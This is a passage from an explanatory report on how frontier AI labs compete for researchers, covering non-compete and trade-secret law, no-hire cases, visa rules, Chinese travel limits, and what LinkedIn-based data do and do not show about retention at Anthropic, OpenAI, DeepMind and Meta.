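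Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that job moves then rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, by Matthew Johnson, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Lipsitz, examined many state-level changes between 1991 and 2014 and found an effect on pay of similar size: going from the enforcement rules of a lenient state to those of a strict one cut earnings by about 3 to 4 per cent.

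The results for start-ups are more mixed. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson (2011), in *Noncompete Covenants*, found that additional venture capital produced more new companies, patents and jobs in states that restrict non-competes than in other states. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of companies founded by people leaving an employer in the same industry, but that the companies they did found were larger and more likely to survive. Non-competes may therefore mostly block weaker ventures. But they could also have delayed a very strong one, Anthropic, which began when a group left OpenAI to compete with it directly.

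Most of the workers in these studies were ordinary employees. A 4 per cent rise would add $40,000 to pay of $1 million. The effect on the pay of the most sought-after researchers may be much larger, as in the bidding example, but nobody has measured it.

### Britain, China and the failed federal ban

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes for some of its staff in Britain, typically for six months, and for up to a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying them during that period. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft and was recruiting for it, wrote publicly that people at the lab were contacting him in despair about how to escape their contracts. Google replied that its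 contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

During a paid year off, much of what a researcher in this field knows can go out of date. For Google, paying someone $1 million to do nothing may be cheap if it denies a rival a year of fresh knowledge. The prospect of such a year also gives candidates a reason to prefer a job in California, or to ask for more money in London.

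Britain has considered reform twice in recent years. In May 2023 the Conservative government announced a three-month limit on non-competes, but it had not legislated by the time it lost office in 2024. In November 2025 the Labour government published a paper with several options, including a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban only for people paid below a certain salary. It took comments until February 2026, when courts were still applying the old test. A ban for lower-paid staff would not help AI researchers. A three-month limit would, unless employers switched to long notice periods during which staff stay at home on full pay, which the 2023 plan would have allowed.

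Chinese law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay monthly compensation during that time. If the contract doesn't set an amount, courts generally use 30 per cent of the person's previous average pay, so an engineer who complies with the non-compete can lose most of their income.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all non-competes. It estimated that the ban would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, about two weeks before it would have taken effect, ruling that the commission lacked the authority to make it. In September 2025 the commission, under new leadership, dropped its appeal and said it would challenge particular employers instead.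 The rule's defeat changed little for the labs in California, but most other states still enforce reasonable non-competes.

### What departing staff may not take

Even in California, employees who leave may not take trade secrets with them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law forbids taking such information by improper means, and disclosing or using it without permission. Employees may still use their general skill and experience.

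This distinction applies to the new hire who has seen seven of ten fixes for an unstable training run fail. They may use their skill at diagnosing such runs, but they may not bring the old employer's code or logs. Telling the new team which seven fixes failed is riskier, because knowledge of failures can also be a trade secret. But if the hire only suggests trying one of the other three, the old employer would struggle to prove anything.

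California courts reject the argument that someone should be kept out of a job because they would inevitably reveal secrets in it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise doesn't let a judge block a job merely because of what a person knows. Employers therefore usually need evidence of copied files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before starting a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

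### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's source code and other secrets. Much of the case concerned Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI had separately accused of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. OpenAI denied having any interest in other labs' secrets and described the suit as harassment by Elon Musk.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already amended its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained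 or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

The ruling makes it harder to sue a lab over its recruits, because their former employer needs to know something about what happened inside the lab. It often can't learn this until a court orders the lab to hand over documents, and a case that is dismissed early may never reach that stage. The ruling doesn't clear any individual of copying files.

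### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit has got further. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. The case concerns hardware, not AI models, but its claims bear more directly on how labs recruit. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices.

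Apple is suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and for breach of the two men's intellectual property agreements. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports the allegations from the court's summary of the complaint. Apple alleges that the men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to learn more from Apple employees who came for job interviews, and that they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. Axios adds that OpenAI allegedly used Apple's internal codenames in the interviews. An interviewer who mentions a codename appears to know about the project already, so a candidate may not realise that they are revealing anything confidential.

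Secrets could plausibly leak in job interviews, as Chinese recruiters and employees said of their own industry, but that is not evidence that OpenAI used interviews to obtain secrets.

Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Liu and Tan, that makes at least 13 people, or about 3 per cent of the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI. The number alone is weak evidence of a company-wide practice. Apple's allegations about interviews would be stronger evidence, if Apple can prove them, because the interviewers were acting for OpenAI, a kind of link that xAI's complaint lacked.

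OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection. According to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, OpenAI also told the court that one of its former employees took confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and it asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

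The court has so far ruled only on requests for evidence, not on whether anyone took a trade secret. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for faster access to records, and allowed Apple to question three individuals and representatives of OpenAI and io Products under oath. He called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports. By 28 October he had also ordered OpenAI to give more details of its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

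### Why rivals cannot agree to stop bidding

Labs could save far more by agreeing not to hire each other's staff than by suing over those who leave. In the bidding example, such an agreement would affect the researcher's pay in the same way as removing Lab B. American competition law treats no-hire agreements much like agreements to fix prices.

In September 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled without paying a fine and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Emails that came out in a later lawsuit showed that Google dismissed a recruiter after Steve Jobs complained in 2007 that the recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer.

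About 64,000 employees brought that lawsuit. The companies and Lucasfilm paid $435 million to settle it, or about $6,800 per person before legal fees. Matthew Gibson's *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* used salaries that employees reported on Glassdoor and estimated that the agreements reduced pay at the companies by 5.6 per cent.

The law forbids companies from agreeing with each other to limit competition for staff, but Anthropic may refuse to match Meta's offers as long as it decides this alone. Companies can also sometimes agree not to recruit each other's staff if a genuine joint project requires it. The frontier labs could be tempted to rely on this exception, since Google owns part of Anthropic and Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but an investment would be a weak justification for a general promise not to hire. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery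 companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for conduct that included a no-poaching agreement made while Delivery Hero held a minority stake in Glovo.

### Visas

Immigration rules matter a great deal in this market because so many researchers are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 were originally from China and 37 per cent from the United States.

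An employer has to file a petition to hire someone on an H-1B visa, and most companies compete for 85,000 new places a year in a lottery that now favours higher-paid jobs. The best-known researchers can often use the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit. An H-1B holder can move to another lab once the new employer files its own petition, but someone who loses their job usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor.

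Waiting for permanent residence restricts job changes more than holding a temporary visa does. In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans overall. They changed jobs much more often when they obtained permanent residence, which suggests that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about 20 per cent.

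In September 2025 President Trump ordered a fee of $100,000 on new H-1B petitions, which had cost employers $2,000 to $5,000. The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B holders, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The fee would add less than 3 per cent to the $3.7 million frontier-lab package in the earlier example. A start-up paying a foreign engineer $150,000 would find the fee much harder to afford, so the richest labs would gain an advantage in hiring from abroad.

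As of the latest rulings, the government could not collect the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston sided with 20 states and found that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorised. An earlier federal ruling had upheld the fee, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg said the Boston decision protects all employers, not only those in the states that sued. An appeals court refused to suspend the decision on 24 July, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. A judge in California later struck down the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had not followed the required procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

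Trump nevertheless extended the order for another year in September, while the appeals continued. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit, to help pay for the immigration system. The department may be calling the charge cost recovery to avoid the objection that it is a tax. Unlike Trump's order, the proposal would cover most foreign students whom companies hire from American universities. It would not normally apply when someone who already has an H-1B moves from one lab to another.

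Immigration restrictions also affect where companies put jobs. Geo News reports that some of the largest users of H-1B visas, including Alphabet, are expanding in India.

### Chinese limits on travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information or that the US might detain them to gain leverage over China. The next month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted foreign travel for some employees and that its parent company was holding their passports.

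The limits seem to have become stricter since then. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two co-founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Such limits can restrict a researcher more than any non-compete, because they rule out moving abroad for a job. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and China has published no general rule for AI researchers, so it is unclear how many are affected.

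## What the records of job moves show

Neither the labs nor any government publishes a record of who moves between frontier labs. Most figures in the press come from data companies that collect online professional profiles, many from LinkedIn, and count changes of employer.

### How data companies count job moves

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, from October 2026, has the best-documented method. The study started with about 535 million employment records, which listed each person's job titles, employers and dates, and sometimes described the work. It classed a job as AI-related if the title or description contained at least one of 213 terms related to AI. When a person's next job was at a company with a different parent, the study recorded a move between the two companies in the year the new job began. The totals showed how many AI workers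 had gone from each company to every other.

Each step can misclassify people. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic whose profile lists only the title "member of technical staff" would probably count as a non-AI worker, but counting everyone with that title would include ordinary software engineers. A move from Google DeepMind to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, doesn't appear in a count based on parent companies but may appear as a departure in one based on LinkedIn's company pages.

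The counts also depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, named two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. Until they did, they would count as having stayed. Other researchers have no profile, and founders of secretive start-ups may leave an old job on display for months. If 25 of 100 recruits have left and five of those haven't updated their profiles, the measured retention rate is 80 per cent instead of 75. People rarely report leaving a job they still hold, so these errors mostly make retention look better than it is.

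### SignalFire's retention figures

The most quoted figures come from a report that the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published on 20 May 2025. It found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The figures cover people hired at least two years earlier, which Jackson gives as 2021 to early 2023, so they joined well before Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign and Anthropic's fastest growth. Fortune (2025) described them as people hired "over the last two years", but most people hired in that period could not yet have completed two years.

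Anthropic's cohort was also small. The company had 85 employees in February 2023, so SignalFire probably tracked about 100 people, and the two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to about two people. If the 100 included the seven co-founders, all of whom stayed, the retention rate for everyone else was 73 out of 93, or 78 per cent, the same as DeepMind's.

The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance, though OpenAI's recruits lived through the board crisis of November 2023 and the departures that followed. Meta's figure is the least useful because it covers the whole company, as Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. It also doesn't distinguish resignations from layoffs, and Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023.

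Anthropic's loss of 20 per cent of recruits over two years is equivalent to 10 to 11 per cent a year, and OpenAI's losses were equivalent to about 18 per cent a year. In its next annual report, SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition among engineers at about 9 per cent across 12 large technology companies. New recruits usually leave at a higher rate than long-serving staff, so Anthropic's record was good, but not extraordinary.

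SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It did not say whether it had compared numbers of people or rates of leaving, which can give very different results. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 40 leave OpenAI for Anthropic and five go the other way, the ratio of people is 8 to 1. But 2 per cent of OpenAI's engineers have moved, compared with 1 per cent of Anthropic's, so the ratio of rates is 2 to 1. SignalFire attributed the DeepMind ratio partly to the size of DeepMind's team, which suggests it was counting people.

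Such ratios can also rest on very few moves. According to IT168's Chinese report *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026), only about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in a year. In the example above, one more engineer returning to OpenAI would cut the 8-to-1 ratio to less than 7 to 1.

SignalFire has a commercial interest in this subject, because it invests in AI start-ups and uses its reports to advertise its data to founders. Two months after publishing the retention figures, it wrote about them with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, and added that 88 per cent of candidates for technical jobs accepted Anthropic's offers. Public profiles don't show which offers people turned down, so that number probably came from Anthropic.

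The 2026 report contains no new retention or flow figures for the labs. It shows that human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2 per cent of the workforce at six of them, a higher share than at the large technology companies. IT168 attributed the 8 to 1 ratio to a SignalFire report of February 2026, but it was already in the May 2025 report. The retention figures still cited in December 2026 describe people who joined more than three and a half years earlier.

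### Newer counts of arrivals and departures

Two other data companies published counts in August 2026. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a lab for each one who leaves.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure, 2025 (Nolan) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Nolan) |
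|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 | Not reported |

The number of arrivals per departure depends heavily on how fast a lab grows. Suppose two labs each start a year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. One hires 300 people and grows by 20 per cent, while the other hires 1,600 and grows by 150 per cent. The first has three arrivals per departure and the second has 16, although both lost researchers at the same rate.

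The growth figures allow a rough correction for this. With 22 arrivals for each departure, Anthropic gained a net 21 people for every one it lost. If its research staff grew by 152 per cent in 2025, its departures equalled about 7 per cent of its research staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 21 per cent for OpenAI, or 13 per cent if its growth that year was only 60 per cent. Anthropic still seems to have kept its staff better than OpenAI did, but by much less than the arrival-to-departure ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest.

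People in AI, which also uses LinkedIn profiles, found that Meta had hired 778 research scientists over twelve months and lost 785, according to Ning. That was an attrition rate of about 19 per cent, the highest of the four frontier labs it covered. The count must include many researchers outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, because losing 785 people at that rate implies a pool of about 4,100 research scientists, and the lab had only about 3,000 staff in 2025. It therefore can't show how many of the famous recruits stayed, although Ning treats it as evidence of a poor return on the industry's most expensive recruiting campaign. Some of those who left were probably among the people Meta laid off that year.

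Zeki's figure for Meta is three arrivals per departure, while the ratio in this count is one to one. Both could be right, because the two counts are based on different job definitions and on periods that only partly overlap.

People in AI also found that Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150 per cent in a year and had a median tenure of only 0.8 years. Fast hiring alone can produce a median this short, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people leave quickly. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, hires another 150 at an even pace over the next year and loses nobody. At 12.5 hires a month, the newest 125 of its 250 researchers all joined within the last ten months, so the median tenure is about 0.83 years. A lab that stayed the same size and replaced a fifth of its staff every year would have a longer median tenure, of just over three years.

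In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median tenure of all Anthropic's employees is about nine months. Growth alone would explain this figure too, since the company had roughly 2,500 employees at the end of 2025 and 5,300 nine months later.

People in AI also reported that nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the past year, which is harder to reconcile with low turnover. In the example with no departures, the proportion is only 60 per cent. To reach about 74 per cent, the lab would have had to lose and replace 35 of its original 100 researchers, a far higher rate than the 7 per cent that Zeki's figures imply. People in AI may have counted some changes of job title as new arrivals, or lost track of researchers who became managers. Ning warns that the data support only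 rough comparisons between companies.

### Google DeepMind's losses

DeepMind had about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publishing rules. It also coincided with much richer offers from rivals, so the cause isn't clear from the timing.

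Nolan also reports a net loss of specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, but the percentages given, 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners, do not show one. If two people joined DeepMind for every one who left, then for every 100 departures it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31, though they became a smaller part of its research staff.

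Author lists on well-known papers provide a simple check on profile data, because anyone can look up the people named. Of 29 people listed on the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, 13 had left by August 2026. That is about 11 per cent a year, close to the rate implied by SignalFire's figure for DeepMind. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model listed 14 authors, of whom only three were still at Meta in August 2025, according to Jackson. That is a loss of more than 40 per cent a year. People who write famous papers attract more offers than their colleagues, so neither figure describes an ordinary researcher.

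### Hiring across listed companies from 2010 to 2022

Academic studies cover many more companies, but their data end before the period that matters most here. The October 2026 study tracked moves among 23,596 listed companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers accounted for 73.0 per cent of moves by AI workers in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. Hiring of other workers was even more concentrated, with the equivalent share at about 83 per cent throughout.

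The researchers also tested whether past hiring makes further hiring easier. In their model, a company that has hired k AI workers attracts new ones at a rate proportional to k raised to the power α. If α is 1, a company with twice as many past hires attracts twice as many new ones. They estimated α at 1.046 for AI workers in the United States and 0.965 for others. Doubling past hires therefore multiplied new AI hires by about 2.06, a slight advantage for companies that were ahead, and other hires by about 1.95.

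Leading companies also lost their places more often in the American AI network than in the network for other workers. The researchers ranked companies with PageRank, a formula that gives a company a high score if it hires from others with high scores. On average, 72.6 per cent of the companies in the top tenth of the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other network. DeepMind's decline and Anthropic's rise would fit this pattern, but the study can't confirm it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and so were not in the data, and DeepMind appeared only as part of Alphabet.

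The researchers stopped at 2022 because the records of job changes become less complete after that. The commercial counts may have the same problem, since they rely on similar profiles to measure the latest twelve months.

Companies that moved sharply up the ranking were later worth about 10 per cent more than similar companies that had not. Hiring well may have made them more valuable, but good prospects could also have attracted both workers and investors. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's record. The other large study of AI workers' moves, by Wang and colleagues, extends to 2023 but measures what companies gain from new hires, not why those workers moved.

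### Moves out of universities

Payroll records avoid many of the faults of online profiles, because an employer reports a new worker's earnings whether or not the worker updates LinkedIn. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published academic papers to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Earlier studies often tracked researchers through their publications, so they tended to lose people who left academia. Researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year after a permanent move to industry.

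The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Moves out of universities accelerated after 2017, the year the transformer paper was published. Most of the increase came from young researchers joining companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too young to be in that group, so the shift began well before the current competition between labs.

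The pay gap at the top also widened. The best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in universities. People who moved to industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The data can't separate the appeal of higher pay from that of better computers, because the same employers offered both.

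Only rough counts exist for the years since then. The Atlantic found that DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to IT168. The pace seems to have increased in 2026. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's summary of reporting by The Information, lists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, who joined Meta in July; Maissam Barkeshli, who left for Anthropic the same month; and Rahul Jain, who went to DeepMind in March.

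A count of such moves can mislead because some are temporary. Jain went on sabbatical. Koyejo and Li co-founded Virtue AI, whose founders Meta soon let go, so both probably left Meta within about three months. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join a lab on leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up industry's computing resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

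Eighty professors are few compared with the 42,000 researchers in the Census study, but each professor would have trained students, including some the labs would later have wanted to hire.

### Mission or rising shares

Anthropic retains a larger share of its staff than its rivals do, hires more people for each one who leaves, and gains more engineers from those rivals than it loses to them. Dario Amodei credits the company's mission. He said in July 2025 that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought" and that some of his staff would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Jackson reported.

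But the shares held by Anthropic's staff also rose in value faster than those of any other large lab. The share price more than doubled between February and May 2026, when the company's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. OpenAI's shares rose by less than half in the ten months to August. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic recorded a paper loss of about $80 billion because the rise forced it to revalue notes tied to its share price.

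Employees who believed in the mission would have stayed, and so would employees who cared only about money and expected the shares to rise. Anthropic's share price increased more than tenfold between its March 2025 funding round and its listing. An engineer who refused $10 million from Meta that summer to keep $1 million of Anthropic shares could have ended up richer, so the refusal might have been a sacrifice, a good investment or both.

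The older SignalFire figures are slightly more informative. DeepMind's retention was much higher than OpenAI's and almost equal to Anthropic's. Yet Alphabet's share price rose by only about half between the spring of 2023 and March 2025, while OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold and Anthropic's about 15-fold. If share growth had been the main reason people stayed, DeepMind's retention should have been much lower than OpenAI's. British non-compete clauses and the smaller number of rival labs in London may have helped DeepMind, but its record shows that a lab could keep people without fast-growing shares.

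Share sales for staff also complicate the comparison. Anthropic held its first in May 2025, after SignalFire had finished counting, whereas OpenAI had already held several. Some of OpenAI's recruits may have left because these sales had given them enough cash to do so.

The well-known moves of 2026 don't settle the question either. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had spent several years working independently, joined Anthropic's pretraining team on 19 May. John Jumper announced on 19 June that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after almost nine years. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, soon followed.

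Karpathy joined shortly before Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion, and Jumper joined less than three weeks after the company announced its draft listing documents. The timing is consistent with wanting shares before a listing, but also with thinking that Anthropic had become the best place to do research.

Jumper also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects over the previous year. Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI a day before Jumper's announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had different reputations on safety, but both were preparing to go public. Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Shazeer and Jeff Dean, left with Dean in August to found Discovery Loop. On the same day, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer,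 Koray Kavukcuoglu.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including rivals' cash, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Five people are too few to show how common each reason was, but their answers suggest that researchers were leaving partly because DeepMind had changed, regardless of what Anthropic offered.

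### Comparisons that could separate the causes

One useful test would be to study candidates who turned down better-paid offers to join Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic offers $500,000 in cash and $1 million in shares a year, and OpenAI offers the same cash and $1.5 million in shares. Choosing Anthropic means taking $500,000 less a year at current share values, but a candidate who expects Anthropic's shares to gain at least 50 per cent relative to OpenAI's would not expect to lose money. Anthropic's 88 per cent acceptance rate can't be used for this test because it includes candidates who had no better-paid offer.

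The listing has made this test fairer. Before 19 November 2026, working at Anthropic was one of the few ways most people could own its shares. Now a candidate who expects the shares to rise sharply can take a higher offer from another lab and buy them on the stock market. Anyone who still accepts less from Anthropic is more likely to be choosing it for the mission, the colleagues or the research.

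Anthropic could also compare its own employees. If it sets grants in dollars, staff who received them in February 2026 got more than twice as many shares as staff who received them in May for the same job. Both groups passed the same kind of culture interview and work for the same mission. If the February group leaves much less often over the following two years, the value of unvested shares is probably the reason. If the two groups leave at about the same rate, the shares matter less than sceptics think.

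A large fall in the share price would be a harsher test of whether the mission keeps employees at Anthropic, because the mission would be unchanged but they would give up less money by leaving. A fall that Anthropic's rivals did not share would be the most informative, since a general collapse would also make the rivals' offers less attractive. If Anthropic's shares halved and departures barely rose, that would be strong evidence that something other than money keeps employees there. If departures rose mainly among people who had joined shortly before the listing, that would support Amodei's worry about why newer recruits came.

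Outsiders could try rough versions of the last two tests using public profiles, but they would have to wait several months for people to update them. They would also need to know who resigned and who lost their job, which profiles rarely show.
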